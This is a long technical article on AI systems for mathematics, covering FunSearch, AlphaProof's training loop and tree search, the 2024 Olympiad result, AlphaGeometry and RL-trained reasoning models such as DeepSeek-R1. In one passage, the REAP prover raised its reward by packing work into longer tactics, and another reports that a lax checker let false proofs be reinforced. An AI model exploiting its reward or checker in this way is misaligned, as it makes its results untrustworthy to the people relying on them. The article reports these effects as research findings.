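FunSearch arguably belongs to the same line of work because good results change what the model proposes next, as in expert iteration, although they do so through the examples in the prompt. Its temperature rule also balances promising programs against neglected ones, as PUCT does for moves in tree search. At least six of the paper's authors had worked on AlphaTensor, which also used a scoring program to search for constructions.

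However, nothing FunSearch learns outlasts the run, because its language model does not change. The model's skill also comes from human-written code, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the method as genetic programming in the broad sense, with the language model replacing hand-designed mutations.

*Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), a critical review, describes it in the same way. The review argues that the excitement was unwarranted because the method looked no more promising than other uses of AI in mathematics and had not made an unusually great contribution. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) calls the cap set result another instance of brute-force search.

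"Brute force" understates the language model's contribution, since random changes failed even with about 25 times as many programs. Davis's doubts about the mathematical contribution look stronger now that new constructions have improved the capacity bound by much more than FunSearch did. The doubts about the method have held up less well, because DeepMind developed it into AlphaEvolve. However, *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) found that most of the loops it tested did no better than independent samples from the same model.

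FunSearch works as a form of genetic programming. It has no value network, which limits what it can do. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say it works best when the checker is fast, the score shows small improvements, and a person can isolate the part to evolve. They put theorem proving outside its scope because it is unclear how to give an unfinished proof a useful score. AlphaZero-style provers use a value network for this.

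## How AlphaProof learns and searches

AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover for Lean, combines a policy network, a value network and tree search, as AlphaZero does. The policy network writes tactics, the value network predicts how many more tactics an unfinished proof will need, and the search uses both. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, when it helped to reach a silver-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes an agent that trains on millions of machine-translated problems and, when a problem is very hard, trains further on variants of it.

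DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's code or data, but two open systems follow its design. Kripner and Straka say the search in their prover, NanoProof, closely follows AlphaProof's. Wang and colleagues adapted the same search for REAP. Both teams chose their own constants and made some changes.

### Pretraining and human proofs

Random tactics prove almost nothing, so AlphaProof's network learned from text before it searched. The network is smaller than a general-purpose language model, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system. One half of the network reads the proof state and the other half writes. DeepMind pretrained the network only on mathematics and code, teaching it to predict the next piece of text and fill in missing passages. This took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one chip running for one day), according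 to figures that Kripner and Straka collected.

The network then trained on about 200,000 human proofs from mathlib, from which it learned the tactics people use and how to write them so that Lean accepts them. A single line of a human proof can contain several rewrites or a whole smaller proof, so for NanoProof, Kripner and Straka built a tool that breaks proofs into small steps and arranges the steps in a tree. The converted version failed Lean's checks for 9.53% of mathlib's tactic proofs. Each of the 258,000 steps they trained on contains a goal, the tactic the human author used, and the depth of the proof below that point, so NanoProof initially learns both its tactics and its value estimates from human proofs.

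### From one million problems to 80 million statements

The provers of 2022 had run short of statements to practise on. DeepMind produced more by *autoformalisation*, the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one. The team fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about one million problems into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). This produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

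A translation can be wrong and still be useful. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post that draws partly on a talk by Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, points out that training requires many problems stated in Lean, whether or not they match the originals. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that $x + 1/x \ge 2$ for every positive $x$, and the translation leaves out "positive". The statement is now false, since $x = -1$ gives $-2$. A prover can show this in Lean:

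```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x + 1 / x ≥ 2 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h (-1)
  norm_num at h1
```

AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a false translation like this one still produces a verified proof to learn from. A prover that could only attempt proofs would use up its whole budget on the statement and learn nothing. Mistranslations with contradictory assumptions are less useful, because any conclusion follows from them at once and the proof teaches the network little about the original problem.

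According to Kripner and Straka, the translation took 100,000 TPU-days and the reinforcement learning that followed took 80,000. The translation therefore used about 108 seconds of one chip's time per statement. NanoProof avoided this computation by training on about 97,000 statements that another project had already formalised.

### The training loop

The main loop is expert iteration on these statements, in which the network trains on the steps of every proof or disproof that Lean verifies. DeepMind ran this loop for weeks before the 2024 Olympiad.

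NanoProof shows the training loop on a small scale. It keeps up to 250,000 steps from its successful proofs in a *replay buffer*. It collects 100 new steps, updates the network twice on random samples from the buffer, and repeats. One tenth of the training data comes from human proofs, which keeps the training stable.

Proofs found by search often contain unnecessary tactics. NanoProof removes these before its network trains on the proofs. In one case, this cut a proof that $x^2 + 49 = (x + 7i)(x - 7i)$ from 30 tactics to three. In a typical run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

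The loop also reinforces false proofs if the checker accepts them. Kripner and Straka first used an interface to Lean that did not send each step to the kernel, and it accepted 12 false proofs that their prover found for miniF2F validation problems. They now have the kernel check what each new tactic adds, and they check every finished proof separately in Lean.

### The matchmaker

AlphaProof has a *matchmaker* instead of a well-matched opponent. This simple rule determines which statements it attempts and how much search it uses on each.

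In NanoProof's version, the prover first attempts each statement a set number of times. The matchmaker then lowers the chance of picking statements that the prover has proved several times in a row, because the prover has little left to learn from them. It does the same for statements that the prover has never proved, because they use up computation without producing training data. Most of the effort then goes to statements that the prover solves only some of the time. The others stay in the collection, so a statement that is too hard at first can be picked again later. Kripner and Straka added their own rule that also lowers the chance of picking any statement with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists.

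The size of each search matters for the same reason. *AlphaProof Paper* reports that DeepMind started with few simulations per search and gradually allowed more, so that early training concentrated on easy problems and did not waste time on impossible ones. REAP follows the same pattern, with 512 simulations per search in its first training stage, doubling at each stage to 8,192 in the fifth.

### Proof states, tactics and reward

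AlphaProof searches an AND–OR tree, with proof states as nodes and tactics written by the policy network as actions. Once every branch is closed, the reward is

$$r = -d,$$

where $d$ is the depth of the proof tree, meaning the number of tactics on its longest branch. This is NanoProof's statement of the rule, in a part of its design that mostly follows AlphaProof.

Take the theorem that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$:

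```lean
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ]
    rw [ih]
    ring
```

The tactic `induction` leaves two goals. The base case is that the sum of no numbers is $0^2$, and `simp` closes it. The induction step assumes the formula for $n$ and proves it for $n + 1$. The first `rw` splits off the last odd number, the second replaces the remaining sum with $n^2$, and `ring` checks that $n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n+1)^2$. The proof has five tactics, but its longest branch has four, so the reward is −4.

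A finished proof also supplies training data for both networks:

| Goal | Tactic to imitate | Tactics still needed on the longest branch |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | `induction n` | 4 |
| Base case | `simp` | 1 |
| Induction step | `rw [Finset.sum_range_succ]` | 3 |
| After the first rewrite | `rw [ih]` | 2 |
| After the second rewrite | `ring` | 1 |

For each row, with goal $s$, tactic $a$ and remaining cost $y$, REAP reduces the loss

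$$\mathcal L = -\lambda_P \log \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \lambda_V \log p(y \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to the tactic, and $p$ is the probability that the value network gives to the correct cost. REAP sorts costs into 32 bands. The weights $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_V$ balance the policy and value terms, and REAP weights the policy at least three times as heavily as the value. REAP and NanoProof train the policy only on tactics from verified proofs, as HyperTree Proof Search did.

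Because the reward counts tactics and ignores how much work each one does, the prover can raise its reward by packing more into one tactic. Wang and colleagues saw this happen in REAP. On 151 problems their prover could solve before, during and after reinforcement learning, the median length of a tactic rose from 19 characters to 66. Tactics also ran more slowly and failed more often. Between the last two checkpoints, the search ran 67% fewer tactics, but Lean's total running time fell by only 25%.

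The goals that a Lean tactic leaves cannot always be proved separately. For example, a prover can reduce $2 \le 5$ to the goals $2 \le m$ and $m \le 5$ without yet choosing $m$. Choosing $m = 7$ would then prove the first goal but make the second false. NanoProof and REAP keep such goals together in one node until a tactic fixes the shared value.

### Backup from the hardest subgoal

The reward determines how values travel up the tree. The depth of a proof is one more than the depth of its deepest subproof, so a tactic $t$ is worth

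$$V(t) = -1 + \min_{c\,\in\,\text{unsolved subgoals}} v(c),$$

where $v(c)$ is the estimated value of subgoal $c$. Since values are negative, the minimum belongs to the subgoal that needs the most tactics. *AlphaProof Paper* confirms that AlphaProof itself passes up the value of the hardest subproof. The averaging in the example below follows REAP.

Suppose the value network first rates the base case at −2 and the induction step at −5, so `induction` is worth −6. Another sampled tactic leaves a single goal rated −6, so it is worth −7. The search chooses `induction` and moves to the induction step, the harder of its two subgoals. For simplicity, each simulation in the table finds the right tactic.

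| After the search has | Base case | Induction step | `induction` |
|---|---|---|---|
| evaluated both subgoals | −2 | −5 | −6 |
| applied the first `rw`, leaving a goal rated −2 | −2 | −4 | −5 |
| applied `rw [ih]`, leaving a goal rated −1 | −2 | −3.67 | −4.67 |
| closed the induction step with `ring` | −2 | solved | −3 |
| closed the base case with `simp` | solved | solved | proof found |

In the second row, the path through the first `rw` takes one tactic plus an estimated two more, so the search passes −3 up to the induction step and averages it with the original −5. The third row adds another −3 to the average. When `ring` closes the induction step, the base case becomes the hardest unsolved subgoal, so its value determines the value of `induction`.

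HyperTree Proof Search would multiply the probabilities of the same subgoals. Suppose the prover has a 90% chance of finding each tactic it still needs. The base case then has a probability of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the induction step $0.9^5 = 0.59$, which gives induction a score of 0.48. The other tactic's single goal has a probability of $0.9^6 = 0.53$. HyperTree Proof Search would therefore rank the other tactic above induction, the reverse of AlphaProof's ranking.

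Multiplying the probabilities has the same effect as adding the lengths of all the branches. AlphaProof's rule counts only the longest branch, so an extra subgoal doesn't lower the value unless its proof is longer than all the others. The difference between the two rules grows with the number of cases. Under AlphaProof's rule, a tactic that leaves eight cases of three steps each is worth −4, and a single calculation of ten steps is worth −10, although the case split needs 25 tactics in all. AlphaProof's reward therefore encourages a prover to divide a problem into many short cases. However, the search still has to prove all eight cases, which takes more simulations than one would expect from a value of −4.

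### Sampling more tactics during the search

AlphaProof runs one search per proof attempt, starting from the theorem, whereas AlphaZero starts a new search after every move. AlphaProof therefore needs to sample tactics more than once at each node, or it could never recover from a poor sample.

AlphaProof's remedy is *progressive sampling*, in which the policy network writes more tactics for a node as the search returns to it. REAP states the rule as

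$$M(s) \le C\,N(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $M(s)$ is the number of times the network has already sampled there. As long as the inequality holds, the network samples again. REAP uses $C = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ and draws six tactics each time. The first batch comes on the first visit, the second after about 150 visits and the third after about 470. Over a full search of 8,192 simulations, the theorem's own node gets about 12 batches, or 72 tactics.

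If the policy gives the necessary tactic a 2% chance on each draw, the first six draws include it 11% of the time, and 72 draws include it 77% of the time. Because $\alpha$ is less than 1, the gaps between batches grow, so the search spends most of its visits exploring tactics it has already sampled. Holophrasm instead added tactics at a steady rate.

Many of the sampled tactics are redundant. In a typical NanoProof run, duplicates reduced the choice of tactics at 32% of nodes. NanoProof also discards tactics that only lead back to a goal already on the same path, which made up 18% of otherwise valid tactics. It also limits how many sampled tactics can begin with the same piece of text. This limit raised its validation score by two percentage points when each search had only 16 simulations.

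### Choosing a branch

In AlphaZero, the values in PUCT lie between −1 and 1. A value that counts tactics can be −30, so it needs rescaling first. The following formulas are REAP's variant, with its own constants:

$$\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1} + c(N)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad c(N) = 0.001 + \log\frac{N(s)+3201}{3200}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tactic that finishes the proof has $V = -1$ and a first term of 1. Each additional step lowers that term by about 1%. In the example, `induction` starts at $0.99^5 = 0.951$ and the other tactic at $0.99^6 = 0.941$. The factor $c(N)$ starts close to zero and grows with the number of visits, so the search first follows the best estimates and explores more widely the longer it goes without a proof.

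The prior $P(s,a)$ also changes. A tactic is a whole line of text, so the probability of any one tactic is tiny, and two reasonable tactics can differ by a factor of millions. REAP divides the logarithm of each probability by 150, which almost removes the difference. For example, if one tactic has a probability of 14% and another has a probability of two in a billion, their priors are 0.53 and 0.47. If the network draws the same tactic several times, REAP adds the weights of those draws. The prior is therefore close to the share of draws that produced the tactic, as in Sampled MuZero.

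At a node with several subgoals, REAP changes the first term to $1 - \gamma^{-V-1}$, so that harder subgoals score higher. Here $V$ is the subgoal's own value, because moving to a subgoal uses no tactic. The induction step gets $1 - 0.99^4 = 0.039$ and the base case gets $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. An unvisited subgoal gets 1, so each is visited at least once, and the search skips solved subgoals. If one subgoal is impossible, this order reveals it before the search does much work on the easy ones.

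The value network seems to matter less in REAP than this design suggests. When Wang and colleagues fixed every value estimate at zero and left the rest of the search unchanged, REAP solved 193 of the 244 miniF2F test problems instead of 195. On the problems both versions solved, its proofs averaged 17.4 tactics instead of 16.5. However, many of these problems hardly need a search. On the 151 problems mentioned earlier, the median successful search passed through the theorem's node only twice. The value network had also already guided REAP's training, so the experiment doesn't show how well REAP would have learned without one.

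### Test-time reinforcement learning

A longer search draws more samples from the same network distribution. If the network assigns almost no probability to the necessary idea, even a very long search is unlikely to find it. Ordinary training doesn't help either, because a problem that the prover never solves produces no proof to learn from.

On hard problems, AlphaProof uses *test-time reinforcement learning*. It generates up to millions of related problems and runs the training loop on them until it solves the original problem. It did this during the 2024 Olympiad. Rute (2024) reported on the Lean community's forum that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had given examples of these variants in an interview, such as the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

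A textbook problem shows why this can work. Suppose $f$ takes rational numbers to rational numbers and satisfies $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$, and the task is to prove that $f(x) = x f(1)$. Some possible variants are:

- Prove that $f(0) = 0$. Setting $x = y = 0$ is enough.
- Prove that $f(nx) = n f(x)$ for every natural number $n$. This takes an induction.
- Prove the original statement for whole numbers only.

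Together the variants contain almost the whole solution. For a fraction $x = p/q$ with $q$ positive, the second variant gives $q f(p/q) = f(p)$, the third gives $f(p) = p f(1)$, and dividing by $q$ finishes the proof. AlphaProof can benefit from the variants without combining them this way. They share the original's assumption about $f$, so training on them makes the policy network more likely to write the useful substitutions and inductions when it attempts the original. The value network also gets examples of which goals are close to a proof.

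Training on variants can make the network much more likely to write a tactic that the original problem needs. If the network writes that tactic once in a thousand draws, it has a 7% chance of writing it at least once in 72 draws. If training on variants raises the rate to one in twenty, that chance becomes 98%. Easy variants also produce successes from the start, so the variants form a curriculum for a single problem.

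Not every variant helps. A prover can settle a statement about numbers below 10 by checking each one, which may reveal nothing about the general argument. A variant can also be false. For example, the statement about $f$ is false for real numbers, where other solutions exist.

According to Lemmata, Hubert's talk suggested that this step was crucial. The changes to the weights serve only one problem, and each problem takes 500 TPU-days, according to Kripner and Straka. At that rate, 160 problems would use as much computation as the whole main reinforcement-learning run, and all 244 miniF2F test problems would take 122,000 TPU-days.

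## The 2024 Olympiad result and the part played by AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaProof's first public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which pre-university students get six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program for plane geometry, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind announced that July that together they had scored 28 of 42 points. The threshold for a gold medal was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

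| Problem | Subject | Contestants with full marks | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Most | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | About a third | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | – | – |
| 4 | Geometry | Most | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | About a third | – | – |
| 6 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the contest's rules and gave full marks to all four. The total was one point short of a gold medal. Lemmata reports from Thomas Hubert's talk that the team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result worth a point on Problem 3. They let it run for an extra day, but it made no progress.

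### The conditions

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the problems. Lean experts then translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Hubert and colleagues say they first consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator also translated Problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly, so the hand translation probably made little difference to the problems AlphaProof solved. A year later, an advanced Gemini model scored 35 points working entirely in ordinary language, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

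Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 asks for every real number $\alpha$ such that $\lfloor\alpha\rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha\rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$ is a multiple of $n$ for every positive integer $n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers. The experts left the answer blank in the Lean statement, and the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidates. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. The candidate "all integers", for example, fails at $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 2$, because $1 + 2 = 3$ is odd. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

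The biggest difference from the human contest was time. When Wieser (2024) announced the result on the Lean community's forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether one could claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem. He supposed the students would also have solved far more with three days each, but he accepted that AlphaProof had faced the harder version of the task, in which the answers are not given.

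### Problem 2: one idea, then routine algebra

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers $(a, b)$ for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n + b$ and $b^n + a$ stops changing once $n$ is large enough. The only such pair is $(1, 1)$, and the key to the proof is looking at remainders after division by $ab + 1$.

If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, then $ab + 1 = 7$. For $n = 5$ the two numbers are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. For $n = 6$ they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. The remainders repeat every six steps, so the greatest common divisor keeps changing, because it is a multiple of 7 at $n = 5, 11, 17$ and so on, but never at $n = 6, 12, 18$ and so on.

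The general argument is the same. Neither $a$ nor $b$ shares a prime factor with $ab + 1$, so the remainders of their powers on division by $ab + 1$ eventually return to 1 and then repeat. One step before both remainders are 1, $a^n$ leaves a remainder that gives 1 when multiplied by $a$. Since $ab$ leaves remainder −1, $a^n$ must leave the same remainder as $-b$, which makes $a^n + b$ a multiple of $ab + 1$. The same holds for $b^n + a$. If the greatest common divisor settles at some value $g$, then $ab + 1$ must divide $g$, so it also divides both numbers one step later. There they leave the same remainders as $1 + b$ and $1 + a$, and $ab + 1$ can divide both of these only if $a = b = 1$.

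Lemmata finds that AlphaProof's proof closely matches one of the official solutions, except that it derives the consequences of $ab + 1$ dividing $g$ before proving that it does. The Lean code is much stranger. Floris van Doorn pointed out on the forum that the proof starts with an induction on the number 12 and completes the whole argument in the base case, leaving a trivial induction step. Another reader compared this to AlphaGo's pointless moves in games it was already winning. AlphaProof's reward does favour short proofs, but a useless tactic lowers it by only one. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, took the odd syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs.

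Lemmata also gave the hint about $ab + 1$ to o4-mini-high, a general language model from OpenAI. The model had failed on the problem without the hint, but produced a valid informal proof with it. Most of the difficulty of this problem is in finding the right number to divide by.

### Problem 6: a long list of cases

Problem 6 concerns functions $f$ from rational numbers to rational numbers. As Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, states it, such a function is "aquaesulian" if every pair $x, y$ satisfies at least one of two equations:

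$$f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)$$

The problem is to find the largest number of different values that $f(r) + f(-r)$ can take for a single such function. The answer is 2, and a proof has to show that some such function gives two values and that none gives more.

For the function $f(x) = 2\lfloor x\rfloor - x$, the sum $f(r) + f(-r)$ is 0 when $r$ is a whole number and −2 otherwise. The first equation holds when the fractional part of $x$ is at least as large as that of $y$, and the second holds when it is at most as large, so one of them always holds. Functions like this are hard to find, since the obvious examples, such as $f(x) = x$, give only the value 0.

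This two-sided structure probably explains why AlphaProof eliminated so few wrong answers. A single example function rules out the answer 1, but ruling out 3 or 10 requires proving that no function gives more than two values, which is the hard half of the problem.

A human solver would typically begin with general facts about $f$, such as that $f(0) = 0$ and that $f$ never takes the same value twice. According to Lemmata, AlphaProof instead repeatedly applied the two equations to particular expressions, which produced a very long list of cases, all of which it proved. Lemmata attributes this style to training that rewards only finished proofs. AlphaProof's reward, which favours splitting a proof into many short cases, may also contribute.

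Gowers had a higher opinion of the solutions. In DeepMind's announcement, he called the discovery of a "non-obvious construction" very impressive and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Both assessments can be right, because Gowers was praising the discovery of an example, while Lemmata objects that the proof of the bound gives a reader little idea of why the statement is true.

### Why the combinatorics problems failed

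In Problem 5, a snail called Turbo tries to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster he has to start again, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find how many attempts he needs to be sure of crossing. The answer is three, and the solution requires almost no mathematical knowledge.

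Stating the problem in Lean is much harder than solving it on paper. The Lean statement must define a strategy as a function that takes everything Turbo has learned so far and returns his next path, and must define what it means for a strategy to succeed against every arrangement of monsters. DeepMind's experts failed to do this in the first day. Gowers observed that people find strategies natural to think about but awkward to formalise.

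The failure also fits AlphaProof's record. Hubert and colleagues tested it on 258 past Olympiad problems outside geometry. With test-time reinforcement learning, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems, 72.6% of the algebra and 20.3% of the combinatorics. At those rates it would solve about 2.6 of the five non-geometry problems set in 2024 on average, so solving three was a normal result. Overall it solved 58.3% of the 258 problems, compared with 43.7% for a 12-hour search on one chip without test-time reinforcement learning.

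The training problems may explain part of the weakness in combinatorics. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the automatic translator produced a correct Lean statement for 81.3% of the algebra problems but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof therefore probably practised on fewer sound combinatorics problems than one would expect from its total of 80 million statements.

### How AlphaGeometry works

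AlphaProof could not attempt Problem 4 because Lean's library lacked much of the geometry needed even to state such problems. DeepMind instead used a different kind of system, which it had introduced that January. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a *symbolic engine* with a language model.

The engine starts from the facts given in the problem and applies fixed rules of geometry, together with algebra on angles, lengths and ratios, until it reaches the conclusion or can deduce nothing new. It cannot add points to the diagram, which many proofs require. When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests a point to add and the engine runs again.

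Suppose a triangle $ABC$ has $AB = AC$, and the task is to prove that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. The engine can't find a proof, so the model suggests adding $D$, the midpoint of $BC$. Triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model without human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on each, and traced every deduced fact back to the conditions it depended on. For example, let $H$ be the point where the altitudes from $B$ and $C$ meet. The engine can prove that $AH$ is perpendicular to $BC$ using $D$ and $E$, the feet of those altitudes. The theorem doesn't mention $D$ or $E$, so the training example presents them as extra constructions within the proof. This produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which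 needed extra points.

AlphaGeometry finds proofs with *beam search*, which extends many sequences of suggested points in parallel and keeps those to which the language model assigns the highest probability. It has no value network, and its searches do not change the model's weights. It solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems set since 2000. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for adding points.

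### AlphaGeometry 2 and Problem 4

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, kept this design and improved each part. The new engine does in about 3.4 seconds a job that took the old one almost 20 minutes. The problem language can now express moving points, as well as sums of angles like the one in Problem 4. The language models are based on Gemini and were trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Several beam searches run at once and share the facts they prove about the original diagram.

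AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the team's 50 problems from the 2000–2024 Olympiads, compared with 27 for its predecessor. Chervonyi and colleagues estimate that an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. Six of the eight unsolved problems involved inequalities or a variable number of points, which the system's language cannot express. The system was also tested on 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for past Olympiads but the organisers had not used, and it solved 20.

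Problem 4 starts from a triangle $ABC$ with incentre $I$, the centre of the circle that touches all three sides. $K$ and $L$ are the midpoints of $AC$ and $AB$, and line $AI$ meets the circle through $A$, $B$ and $C$ again at $P$. The other line parallel to $AC$ that touches the inner circle crosses $BC$ at $X$, and the corresponding line parallel to $AB$ crosses $BC$ at $Y$. The task is to prove that angles $KIL$ and $XPY$ add up to 180°.

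Midpoints and incentres rarely combine well, and a human contestant would usually turn to trigonometry or coordinates. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, $E$, on line $BI$ with a right angle at $E$ between $A$ and $B$. This connects the midpoint $L$ to the rest of the diagram, because the midpoint of a right triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners. Two pairs of similar triangles follow:

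- $ABE$ and $YBI$ each have a right angle and share half of the angle at $B$.
- $ALE$ and $IPC$ each have two equal sides, with an angle between them equal to the angle at $B$.

The engine then compares side lengths to show that triangle $ALI$ is similar to $CPX$, and $AKI$ to $BPY$. Line $AI$ splits angle $KIL$ into two parts, which therefore equal the angles at $X$ and $Y$ in triangle $XPY$. The third angle of that triangle is $XPY$, so angles $KIL$ and $XPY$ add up to 180°.

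### Which method earned which points

AlphaProof, trained by AlphaZero-style reinforcement learning, earned 21 of the 28 points. Silver started at 22, so AlphaProof alone would have finished at the top of the bronze range. AlphaGeometry 2, which its developers say uses no reinforcement learning, earned the other seven points. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might help with the problems it has not solved.

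Later work also casts doubt on how much the language model contributes in geometry. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues combined AlphaGeometry's engine with Wu's method, an older technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) replaces the language model with points chosen at random or by simple rules. The table gives results on the original 30 problems.

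| Method | Language model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| The same engine with Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Random extra points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| Extra points chosen by simple rules | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

The program that chooses points by simple rules also solved the 2024 geometry problem within 20 seconds, about as fast as AlphaGeometry 2. A fast engine that can test many points makes up for much of what a learned model would add. No comparably simple method is known to have solved the three problems that AlphaProof solved.

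### Would it carry over to research?

Buzzard doubted that the result meant much for research mathematics. He argued that Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques, while mathematicians could not yet state the interesting conjectures of his own field in Lean. Gowers told *The New York Times* that if DeepMind could solve some hard Olympiad problems, "a useful research tool can't be all that far away". Morrison imagined a modest first use, in which a mathematician asks the system whether a small lemma is true and benefits from a "yes" even if the proof is unreadable. The research results of 2026 have supported the optimists' view, though many came from methods quite unlike AlphaProof's.

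## Language models that learn to reason without tree search, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, two months after DeepMind announced AlphaProof's Olympiad result, OpenAI released o1, a language model that learned to reason in ordinary text through reinforcement learning. The model writes a *chain of thought*, a long passage of reasoning, before its answer. A checker scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring chains more likely. This approach doesn't use AlphaZero's tree search, and often omits its value network too.

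OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a number. GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the answer was chosen by vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning on each problem. OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its own in January 2025.

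### Training on checked answers

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started from a 671-billion-parameter language model trained only to continue text. The company produced its first result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to this model, without first training it on human solutions.

Each training step takes 32 questions, and the model writes 16 complete responses to each. In mathematics, a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. In programming, the checker runs the code on test cases. A smaller rule rewards the right output format. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each response with the others to the same question:

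$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. If four of the 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its $A_i$ is +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so R1-Zero, like AlphaProof, needs problems that it solves only some of the time.

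GRPO uses the group average in place of the value network in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older and more common algorithm. The value network predicts the final reward from each point in the text. DeepSeek considered this especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later contradict or revise what it has written. In a test on a smaller model, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO. It nearly matched GRPO when set to rely on the actual final reward instead of the value network's predictions along the way.

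A single score for thousands of words is a crude training signal because, as in REINFORCE, it also rewards any bad steps in a successful chain of reasoning. DeepSeek compensated by having R1-Zero generate about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 training steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of reasoning became much longer, with more passages that check earlier steps or try another approach.

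Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including much mathematics and code and some answers written by OpenAI's models. With the same training, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, but models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. To rule out copied reasoning as the explanation for the gains, DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before o1. It scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally fine-tuned version.

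DeepSeek-R1, the final model, added training on readable, human-edited chains of thought and on general questions. It scored 79.8%.

### Searching within one chain

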